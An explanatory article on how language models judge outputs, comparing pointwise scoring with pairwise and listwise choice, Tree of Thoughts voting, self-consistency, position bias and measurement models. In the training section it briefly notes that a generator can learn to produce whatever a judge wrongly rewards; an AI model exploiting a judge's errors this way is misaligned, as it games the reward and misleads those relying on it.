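# Choosing the best option or scoring each one: how language models judge output quality, including their own

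## Two ways for a model to judge outputs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. The user's text is called the prompt, and the model's continuation is called the output. The same prompt can yield different outputs because the model usually picks each word partly at random. Some outputs will be better than others, so a person or a program has to judge which ones are better.

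Language models now do much of the work of judging outputs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They argued for it because human evaluation, the standard way to find out what people prefer, is slow and expensive, and because a simple program can't check replies to open-ended questions, which have no reference answer.

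The judge is the language model that assesses the outputs, and the generator is the model that produced them. One model can fill both roles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines using a model as a judge as having a capable model evaluate the outputs of other models or its own. A reward model does a related job: it is a network that has learned from examples of preferred and rejected answers to score answers numerically. It typically does so without any written reasoning, as Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *J1*. A judge can write out an analysis before giving its verdict.

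A model can judge several outputs by scoring each one separately (absolute rating) or by looking at them together and choosing the best (comparative judgement). Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method for searching through partial solutions, offers both.

### What judging is for

Four uses of model judges recur in the research. One is search, in which the generator proposes several possible next steps towards a solution, the judge chooses which of them to develop, and the cycle repeats. The judge is assessing unfinished work, so it has to predict where each step will lead.

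In best-of-n, the generator writes n complete answers to one prompt and the system returns the one the judge prefers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines this as scoring every candidate and returning the one with the highest score, with ties broken at random. The user receives only the selected answer, so a mistake in choosing it affects them directly.

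Judges also compare whole models. Two chatbots answer the same list of questions, a judge assesses the answers, and the chatbot with the better total ranks higher. For this purpose, Zheng and colleagues built MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Each verdict has little effect on the total, and random errors tend to cancel over many questions, but a consistent bias towards one kind of answer does not.

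The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces an output, the judge returns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a judge is useful here because, outside areas such as mathematics and code, there is often no explicit rule to supply the reward. A judge's errors cause more trouble in training than elsewhere, since the generator can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

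### Five plans for one essay

Suppose the task is an essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars, and the generator has written five short plans:

1. Tell the history of the street, give the case for and against, and end with a recommendation.
2. Follow one shopkeeper through a working day before the closure and another day after it.
3. List the benefits: cleaner air, fewer accidents, room for market stalls.
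4. Open with the hardest objection, access for disabled residents, answer it, and then make the positive case.
5. Explain how traffic lights work, then argue for the closure.

For an absolute rating, the judge gets one plan per prompt. A prompt for the fourth plan might read:

> The task is to write an essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars. The plan is to open with the hardest objection, which is access for disabled residents, then answer it and make the positive case. Discuss in a few sentences how clear, relevant and persuasive the resulting essay would be. On the last line, write a whole number from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent).

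A program sends five prompts of this kind, reads the number off the last line of each reply, and sorts the plans. The judge rates each plan without seeing the other four. Zheng and colleagues call this single answer grading, but most later papers call it pointwise scoring. Zheng and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 10, *PersEvalBench* (2026) uses 1 to 5, and Landesberg uses 0 to 100. Some prompts ask for a category in words instead.

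Before a judge model writes a score such as "7" on the last line, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or digit. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, use those probabilities to compute an average score. If the judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the written score would normally be 7, but the average is 7.4.

For a comparative judgement, one prompt holds all the plans:

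> The task is to write an essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars. Here are five plans for the essay, numbered 1 to 5. [The five plans follow.] Discuss how they differ in clarity, relevance and persuasiveness. On the last line, write the number of the plan that would lead to the best essay.

This is a listwise judgement because more than two options appear together. With two, it would be pairwise. In the listwise experiments in *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the judge picks the best candidate without ranking the rest, which keeps the task short. Pairwise judging takes more work because five plans make ten pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, as Zheng and colleagues warn. The system then needs a tournament, which is a schedule of comparisons and a rule for combining their results into one winner.

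The two kinds of prompt also give the judge different instructions. Zheng and colleagues ask for an explanation before the verdict in both, but only their pairwise prompt tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The single-answer prompt in *J1* tells the judge to work out what an ideal answer would look like and measure the actual answer against it. An absolute rating can therefore also involve a comparison, with an imagined answer instead of a rival one.

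### What goes in and what comes out

Switching from the rating prompt to the choosing prompt lets the judge see the other plans and also removes the need to assign a number. If its decisions improve, either change could be the cause. Seeing Plan 4 next to Plan 5 may help the judge identify how irrelevant the traffic lights are. Or the judge may already have been able to identify this, but not to distinguish reliably between a 6 and a 7.

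Whitehouse and colleagues keep the two apart more clearly than most. They trained judges in four arrangements, which differ in what the judge receives and what it has to return:

| The judge receives | The judge returns | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A score | The higher of two scores from separate prompts |
| Two answers | A choice | The choice |
| Two answers | A score for each | The higher score |
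| Two answers | A score for each, and a choice | The choice |

The top row is absolute rating and the row below it is comparative judgement. In the mixed case, the judge receives two answers and returns only scores. This combines the context of a comparison with the output of a rating, so it is useful for finding out whether seeing other answers or changing the form of the output matters. In the essay example, the judge would receive all five plans and return five numbers. Plan 2 might get a 7 when scored alongside the others and an 8 when scored alone.

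Researchers use different names for the mixed case. Wang and colleagues call it "pairwise scoring" and use "pairwise ranking" only for a plain choice between two texts. Liu and colleagues call a method "pointwise" whenever each response gets its own score, even if the judge read several responses in the same prompt. From here on, "absolute rating" means that the judge was given only one output.

A judge that scores one answer at a time can still be trained on pairs. *J1* trained its single-answer judge entirely this way. The judge scored each answer in a pair in a separate prompt and earned a reward when the better answer got the higher score. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also uses contrasting pairs to train a judge that only rates single items.

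### Order and level

Picking the best plan requires only the order of the plans. If a harsh judge scores five plans 2, 4, 3, 5 and 1, and a lenient judge scores them 6, 8, 7, 9 and 5, both pick Plan 4. But if the system writes the essay only when some plan scores at least 6, and otherwise asks for new plans, the harsh judge rejects all five and the lenient one accepts four. This decision depends on the level of the scores, which is where they fall on a scale whose numbers have a fixed meaning.

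Landesberg puts the distinction into a formula. The score of candidate *i* for prompt *x* splits into two parts,

S(x, i) = μ(x) + ε(x, i),

where μ(x) is the average score of all the candidates for that prompt and ε(x, i) is the amount by which this candidate differs from the average. Best-of-n depends only on ε, because μ is the same for every candidate and drops out. A correlation between judge and human scores over thousands of prompts mixes the two parts. A judge that can tell which prompts tend to get good answers may therefore correlate well with people and still be poor at separating five answers to one prompt.

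Comparisons on their own say nothing about level. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show why with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices from 1952. If two answers have underlying qualities *a* and *b*, the model gives the probability that a person picks the first as

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Adding 5 to both qualities leaves the probability unchanged, because the factor exp(5) cancels. Two excellent answers can therefore produce the same record of choices as two terrible ones, and a system that learns from such records may return what Rho and Lee call the "least bad" of several unacceptable answers.

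Their remedy is to let the people comparing the answers reject them all. This "outside option" has a quality of zero by definition, so answers above zero are acceptable for that prompt and answers below zero are not. The threshold can differ between prompts, and may be higher for a factual question than for a request for a poem. A comparative prompt for the essay plans could similarly add a sixth choice, that none of the plans is worth using.

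A choice with an outside option carries some information about level, while a score may carry very little. The single-answer judge in *J1*, for example, was rewarded for putting two scores in the right order, and nothing in that training ties a 7 to any particular level of quality.

Some tasks require judging an output's quality on its own, however hard that is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) mentions grading against a rubric and feedback to students, where a pupil's mark should not depend on who else handed in work. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation* has a judge that gates each step of a process as it runs, when there is only one step to look at and nothing to compare it with. Rho and Lee give the example of a customer service chatbot that should pass a query to a human when none of its draft replies is good enough.

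### Labels, ties and position

Researchers can check a judge's verdicts against ground truth or human labels. Ground truth is a fact about the output that does not depend on taste, such as whether the final number in a maths solution is correct. The five essay plans have no ground truth, so researchers must instead ask people to read the plans and label the one they prefer. Chatbot Arena, the second benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, collects such labels from the public. A user puts one question to two anonymous chatbots, votes for the better reply, and learns the chatbots' identities only after voting.

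Human judges disagree, and papers handle this differently. MT-bench has several human verdicts for each pair of answers, and Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs where the verdicts were unanimous. This makes the test cleaner but probably easier. The reference that Landesberg calls the "oracle" varies by experiment. It is a stored score for each response in the main benchmark, correctness in a mathematics test, and another language model's labels in some smaller trials.

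Under absolute rating, two outputs tie whenever the judge gives them the same score. In a comparison, they can tie only if the prompt allows it. Shi and colleagues use both a prompt with two options and one that adds a third option for a tie. In best-of-n selection, if several outputs tie for the top score, the pick among them is random. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the selected answer will have an average quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best candidate.

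How a paper counts ties can also change its results. Wang and colleagues award half a point for a tie, while *PersEvalBench* counts a pair as correct only if the better response scores strictly higher. A judge that gives many equal scores will look worse under the stricter rule, even though its scores haven't changed.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. If the judge picks Plan 1 from the list above, but picks Plan 5 when the list is reversed, it may be choosing whatever comes first. Shi and colleagues call a preference for the first place primacy and a preference for later places recency. The usual check is to repeat the comparison in another order, which takes two prompts in total for two outputs. For longer lists, Shi and colleagues rotate the order so that each candidate takes each place once, which would take five prompts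 for the essay plans. The mixed case needs the same precaution, and Wang and colleagues average its scores over both orders.

Under absolute rating there is no order to swap, so this bias cannot arise between the candidates, but ties are more likely. Zheng and colleagues in effect turn the first problem into the second: they count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise they may call the result a tie. Whitehouse and colleagues use a single column to report both kinds of result that lack a stable winner: reversed verdicts for judges that compare and equal scores for judges that rate.

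## How step-wise voting works in Tree of Thoughts

Tree of Thoughts borrows its vote from self-consistency, a method for questions with one short correct answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question instead of one, set the reasoning aside, and returned the final answer that occurred most often:

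answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a).

Here aᵢ is the final answer of sample *i*, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of samples that gave the answer *a*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, counting answers this way raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The method assumes that correct chains of reasoning end at the same answer and that wrong ones are spread across several, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. One sample will probably be wrong, but over many samples the right answer will get about four times as many votes as any other.

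Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned a higher probability. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The model had assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, which the researchers took as a sign that it couldn't distinguish well between correct and incorrect ones.

Counting votes for each answer only works if some answers match. Many solutions to a maths problem may end in "18", but no two essays will be identical, so each essay would get one vote. For this reason, Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of answers, and suggested that open-ended text would need a way to measure whether two outputs agree. Tree of Thoughts avoids this problem by having the model vote on numbered options.

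### A search through partial solutions

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, treat solving a problem as a search through a tree. Each point in the tree is a state,

s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ],

where *x* is the problem and the *z*'s are the steps taken so far, which they call thoughts. A thought is an equation in an arithmetic puzzle, a word in a crossword, and a short plan in a writing task. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for the model to judge where each one leads. In self-consistency the chains run separately from start to finish, as Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, while a tree can branch at any step. The search can therefore drop a bad step before the generator builds on it.

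To choose which of the generator's thoughts to develop, Yao and colleagues offer two evaluators.

The value evaluator rates one state on its own, using either a number from 1 to 10 or a category such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". In Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, a state with 5, 5 and 14 left is promising because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, while a state with 1, 2 and 3 left is hopeless because the numbers are too small. The judge can often tell after trying a few sums.

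The vote evaluator is a listwise comparative judgement, in which the judge picks the most promising state, s*, from a set *S*. The value of each state is then

V(s) = 1[s = s*],

so the winner gets 1 and every other state gets 0. Yao and colleagues recommend voting when success is hard to value directly, and give the coherence of a passage as an example. They call this "similar in spirit to a 'step-wise' self-consistency strategy".

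Both evaluators can run several times, and the search adds up the results. Breadth-first search evaluates all the candidates at one level of the tree, keeps the *b* candidates with the highest totals, and moves to the next level. For Game of 24, Yao and colleagues sampled three ratings per candidate and kept five candidates. Each rating is a word, which has to be converted to a number before the ratings can be added. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) gives the example of 2 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible". On that scale, a candidate rated "sure", "maybe" and "maybe" totals 4.

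With voting, a plan's total is the number of votes it receives. If five votes are cast on the essay plans for the main street, Plan 4 might get three, Plans 1 and 2 one each, and Plans 3 and 5 none. Getting no votes is much weaker evidence against a plan than "impossible" is in Game of 24, because Plan 3 may be good and still never come first. Sharon similarly points out that in open-ended tasks the search discards branches because they ranked lower, which doesn't make them invalid.

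Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, and turns back unless the value of the current state exceeds a threshold. That test needs an absolute score, which a vote can't supply, because with only one option to choose from, V(s) would be 1 however bad the plan was. Sharon points out that votes also can't rank states that branch from different parents. Three votes against weak rivals may be less evidence of a good plan than two votes against strong ones. Rho and Lee's outside option would provide a threshold, but the vote prompt in Tree of Thoughts doesn't include such an option.

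### Ten drafts and ten votes

Yao and colleagues used voting for a creative writing task. GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. The procedure had two rounds:

1. GPT-4 wrote five plans independently. A second prompt presented all five plans and told GPT-4 to analyse them and conclude which was most promising. The system sampled five replies to this prompt and kept the plan with the most votes.
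2. GPT-4 wrote five passages from the winning plan, and another five votes decided which passage to return.

Like self-consistency, step-wise voting asks the model the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer. The question is multiple choice, and the only possible answers are the numbers 1 to 5, so votes can match even though the plans are all different.

Each sample in self-consistency is a new attempt at the problem, while each vote in Tree of Thoughts is a judgment of attempts that already exist. If ten attempts reach 18 by different routes, their agreement is evidence for 18, because they could have reached many other numbers. Five votes sampled from one prompt all depend on the same plans in the same order, so anything that biases one vote, such as a plan's position or confident tone, may bias all of them. Some agreement is also likely by chance, since five random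 votes among five plans would put at least two on the same plan 96% of the time.

Counting and voting can also favour different outputs. Suppose four of the five plans were variations on Plan 1, and the other was Plan 4. A method that counted similar plans would pick a version of Plan 1, because the generator writes that kind most often, but a vote could still pick Plan 4.

### When extra votes help

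Suppose there are two options, and each vote independently picks the better one 60% of the time. A majority of five votes is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

Five votes are therefore right 68% of the time, and twenty-five votes would be right about 85% of the time. But if each vote is right only 40% of the time, five votes are right 32% of the time. Extra votes make the result more likely to be whatever the judge tends to pick, whether or not that pick is right.

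Extra votes don't correct an error that all the votes share. If a judge always picks correctly for 60% of pairs and always picks wrongly for the other 40%, the majority of a thousand votes will be right for 60% of pairs, the same as a single vote.

Most judges are probably somewhere in between. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, which again averages 60%. The majority of five votes would be right 99% of the time on the easy half but only 16% on the hard half, or 58% overall, so voting would make this judge slightly worse. More generally, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling can reduce random variation without reducing a shared systematic error.

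*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" to describe problems on which a majority vote of 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) cites results showing that majority voting lowered two models' accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the answer options cut the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%, because some of the agreement between samples had come from the position of the options. Those samples were answers to exam questions, but a vote on plans is also multiple-choice and is open to the same error.

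Shuffling the plans between votes should help, because a bias toward certain positions then favors different plans in different votes, and counting the votes can reduce its effect. Taking votes from different models also helps to the extent that their errors differ.

### The results from 2023

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023, mainly with GPT-4. For the writing task, GPT-4 also scored the coherence of each passage from 1 to 10. Passages written directly averaged 6.19, chain-of-thought passages (one plan, then one passage) averaged 6.93, and Tree of Thoughts passages averaged 7.56. Some of the authors then compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each passage. They preferred Tree of Thoughts in 41 pairs and chain-of-thought in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent.

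The votes probably account for most of this gain. A random pick from five passages is on average no better than a single attempt, so the votes must have picked better plans or passages than chance would. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether rating each plan and passage separately would have worked as well or better.

Rewriting worked about as well as voting. In another setup, GPT-4 checked whether its passage was "perfectly coherent" and rewrote it if not, up to five times. This raised the score of directly written passages from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the Tree of Thoughts score. The same process raised the Tree of Thoughts passages to 7.91.

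Yao and colleagues also tried voting on 100 questions from each of two datasets with known answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 90%, against 86% for chain-of-thought. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, it was 83%, against 82%. Differences of four questions and one question are too small to show much about voting.

The best-known result comes from Game of 24, where the judge gave ratings instead of votes. Chain-of-thought solved 4% of the puzzles, and self-consistency with 100 samples solved 9%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one candidate per step and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, so checking candidates early helped. Even a perfect checker choosing from 100 finished chain-of-thought attempts per puzzle would have solved only 49% of the puzzles.

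Yao and colleagues then replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as generator, as judge, or as both:

| Generator | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 19% |

In Game of 24, replacing GPT-4 with a weaker model lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points when only the judge was replaced and by 43 when only the generator was. The hard part of the puzzle was coming up with good steps. The result may not carry over to essays, since a judge can check a Game of 24 step with simple arithmetic but has no such check for a writing plan.

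The judge's mistakes did more harm in the crosswords. Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search on 20 five-by-five puzzles. After each new word, GPT-4 considered whether the remaining clues had possible answers, and the search turned back if it rated any clue "impossible". Tree of Thoughts filled in 60% of the words correctly, against 15.6% for chain-of-thought, and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words that it didn't recognise, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda".

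When Yao and colleagues turned off this pruning, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%. But the search reached the full solution to four puzzles, including three it had failed to solve with pruning. It returned only one of those four solutions, because its rule for choosing the final grid missed the others. The ratings helped on average, but a single wrong "impossible" rating could prune the only path to the solution.

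Searching made Tree of Thoughts more expensive than chain-of-thought. A Game of 24 puzzle cost $0.74 with Tree of Thoughts, compared with $0.47 for 100 chain-of-thought attempts. A writing task cost $0.32, compared with $0.07 for chain-of-thought.

None of these experiments compares voting with rating, because no task used both. Game of 24 and the crosswords used ratings, while the writing task and the two question sets used votes. The advice to vote when quality is hard to score was a reasonable guess that only later search experiments tested directly.

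Another weakness of the coherence scores is that GPT-4 wrote the passages, voted on them and scored them. If GPT-4 is biased towards some feature that readers don't care about, it will select passages with that feature and then give them higher scores. The human comparison is better evidence, although the people who compared the passages also invented the method.

### Asking which answer agrees with the others

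Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) extended self-consistency to open-ended text in another way in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. They sampled several responses, usually eight, put them all into one prompt, and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. This is a listwise judgement, like the vote in Tree of Thoughts, but the model picks the response that agrees most with the others, which may not be the best one. It also makes this choice only once, while Tree of Thoughts adds up five votes.

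When the answers were short enough to count, universal self-consistency did about as well as counting. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K with it and 90.4% with ordinary self-consistency. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions where counting isn't possible, universal self-consistency raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%, as measured by a model trained to predict human verdicts.

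Chen and colleagues argue that consistency is easier to judge than quality because, on maths problems, the model's choice matched the one found by counting answers more often than it was correct. This is convincing for maths, where agreement means that two numbers match, but less so for longer text. When they asked the model to choose the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, the score rose from 40.2 to 42.4. The score measures overlap with the wording of an expert's summary, so detailed summaries may have an advantage, but consistency was not the best criterion for that test.

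Chen and colleagues also shuffled the responses into five random orders, and accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about 0.3 points. The model could still have picked different responses in different orders without changing overall accuracy much. Accuracy on GSM8K was lower with sixteen responses than with eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and couldn't count reliably.

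Later variants try to fix other weaknesses. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) merges the parts that several responses agree on, so the final text may differ from each of them. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) criticises universal self-consistency because the extra prompt adds delay and the judge may be biased. The paper instead compares short numerical summaries of the responses.

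### Voting on every step of a long task

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

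They gave each move to a separate call of the model. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

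pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the chance of choosing the right move is 77%. For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is about 99.9%. The required lead grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error using a lead of three and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

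This is more literally step-wise self-consistency than the vote in Tree of Thoughts, because the model isn't asked to judge a list of options. Each vote is an independent answer to "what is the next move?", and two votes agree only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

The formula requires *p* to be above one half and the errors to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked independence by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the system accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced the problem, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

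*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where a model's errors aren't independent. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of *n* pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves are easy for the models, but at a few positions a model gets the move wrong more than half the time. Step-by-step voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76% at *n* = 11, but o4-mini never succeeded at *n* = 13. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run at *n* = 14, in none at *n* = 15, and in 96% at *n* = 16. The puzzle was easier at *n* = 16 than at *n* = 15 because it didn't include the positions where GPT-5.2 repeats the same mistake.

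Their solution was to collect votes from more than one starting point. When the first votes on a move disagree, the system has the model play eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then counts which move each attempt makes at the disputed step. This made the votes useful again: GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with *n* = 15, and o4-mini reached 76% with *n* = 13.

### What reasoning models have changed

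Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which can include trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Such a model can therefore do in one output some of what Tree of Thoughts does with many prompts. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that leading models solve in one attempt many problems that once required repeated sampling. The gains from extra samples levelled off early, and accuracy sometimes fell with more samples.

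*TSLM* (2026) tested a model trained to run a tree search within its own output. The model scored 100% on 10-by-10 grid puzzles, compared with 95% for Tree of Thoughts. On 20-by-20 grids, it scored 91.5%, while Tree of Thoughts fell to 42.7%. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) still uses external search, and it solves 81% of Game of 24 puzzles with less text than Tree of Thoughts.

Reasoning can also leave fewer problems on which voting could make a difference. Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with their reasoning mode on and off, sampling eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. With reasoning off, fewer than half the samples were correct on 37% of problems. Turning it on cut that share to 14%.

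But the remaining errors were more alike. On competition maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model were identical rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. It also rose on multiple-choice questions, which are the closest match to a vote among plans. On GPQA-Diamond, it went from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. If model judges behave the same way, a reasoning judge will be wrong less often, but its five votes will agree more often when it is wrong.

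Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, examined how many of the remaining errors could be fixed. They collected 16 answers to each of 150 competition maths problems from each of three open reasoning models. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing from those answers could have fixed fewer than half of the errors.

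They then sampled eight more answers from the same model and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the new ones agreed on an alternative. This rarely changed the result, and never did when seven of the eight had to agree. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When six of eight programs had to agree, this method corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases without replacing any correct answers with wrong ones.

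## Why comparing can be easier: measurement theory and studies of people

Yao and colleagues advised voting when the quality of an option is hard to score, but they didn't explain why choosing would be easier. Psychologists, statisticians and examiners have studied that question in people for about a century. Their theory describes when comparing should beat scoring, and in their experiments it often does, though the margin varies widely between tasks.

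### Two models of a comparison

Show someone the same two samples of handwriting on two different days, and they may prefer a different one each time. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary around a typical value *S* with a standard deviation σ. The person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Thurstone's law connects the distance between two samples to how often people prefer one of them:

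S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the share of choices that went to sample 1, converted to standard deviations of a normal distribution (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes 1). The correlation *r* describes whether the two impressions err in the same direction during one comparison. Turned round, the law gives the probability of a choice:

P(1 beats 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) ),

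where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. In the simplest version, which Thurstone calls Case V, both samples have the same σ and *r* is zero. If people then prefer one sample 76% of the time, the two are about one σ apart. A researcher can therefore build a numerical scale out of choices, without asking anyone for a number.

The Bradley–Terry model, introduced earlier, swaps the normal curve for a logistic one. Its formula, in terms of the gap between the two qualities *a* and *b*, is

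P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Chess ratings use the same formula with different units. The formula makes a prediction that researchers can check. If Plan 4 beats Plan 1 in 73% of comparisons and Plan 1 beats Plan 3 in 73%, each gap is 1. The gap between Plans 4 and 3 is then 2, so Plan 4 should beat Plan 3 in 88% of comparisons. Both models place every option on a single line, so they fail if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as model judges sometimes do.

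The version of this formula for lists, the Plackett–Luce model, gives each option a chance of winning proportional to exp(quality). It implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list, which is doubtful when some options are near copies. Suppose a judge prefers Plan 1's approach to Plan 4's in 60% of votes, and the generator has written four versions of Plan 1. If the votes for Plan 1 spread evenly over its versions, each gets 15%, and Plan 4 wins with 40%. Such vote splitting can affect any vote on a list, including the one in Tree of Thoughts.

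### What a shared standard removes

Thurstone noticed that someone in a generous mood will think better of both handwriting samples. The two errors are then positively correlated (*r* is positive), and much of the error cancels when the samples are compared. This is the main theoretical reason to expect comparing to work better than scoring.

Suppose the score a judge gives to an option is

score = q + c + e,

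where *q* is the option's quality, *c* is how generous the judge's standard is at that moment, and *e* is the error in judging this particular option. If the judge scores two options in separate prompts, each score has its own *c* and its own *e*. The difference between the scores is

(q₁ − q₂) + (c₁ − c₂) + (e₁ − e₂),

and its random part has a variance of 2σ_c² + 2σ_e². If the judge sees both options together and applies one standard to both, c₁ equals c₂ and the variance falls to 2σ_e².

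Suppose the quality gap is 0.5, the error *e* has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge's standard *c* drifts with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge scores the options separately, the random part of the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2.5 ≈ 1.58, so the judge orders the pair correctly with probability Φ(0.5 / 1.58) ≈ 62%. If the judge sees both options together, the standard deviation falls to √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the probability rises to Φ(0.5 / 0.71) ≈ 76%. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.8 in Thurstone's formula has the same effect.

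Averaging several scores would also work, but the judge would have to score each option five times, or ten prompts for the pair, to reach the 76% it gets from seeing both options together in one prompt. Even this assumes that the standard varies independently from one prompt to the next.

If the judge's standard is stable, σ_c is zero and separate scoring also gets 76% of pairs right. A constant offset, like that of the harsh judge described earlier, doesn't change this, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparison has an advantage only when the standard drifts between one score and the next. An error tied to the option itself, such as overrating it for its long words, is part of *e*, and seeing the options together doesn't remove it.

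Looking at two options together can also introduce new errors. Suppose the judge in this example adds one point to whichever option comes first. It will pick the better option 98% of the time when that option is first and 24% of the time when it is second, an average of 61%. Position bias of that size would cancel the benefit of comparing, unless the system shows each pair in both orders and combines the results.

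Thurstone described another such error, contrast, in which a very good sample makes its neighbour look worse than it would alone. The errors in judging the two samples then go in opposite directions, so *r* is negative. With a stable standard and *r* at −0.5, the judge in the example would order 72% of pairs correctly by comparing the samples and 76% by scoring them separately. Thurstone expected contrast to be weak for complex material such as handwriting and children's drawings, and stronger for lifted weights and shades of grey.

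### Coarse scales and harder problems

A judge with a perfectly stable standard can still lose information by rounding. Suppose two plans differ in quality by half a point and the judge can give only whole-number scores. If the plans' qualities are spread evenly along the scale, the two plans get the same score half the time. If those ties are broken at random, only 75% of all pairs end up in the right order, even though the judge made no other error.

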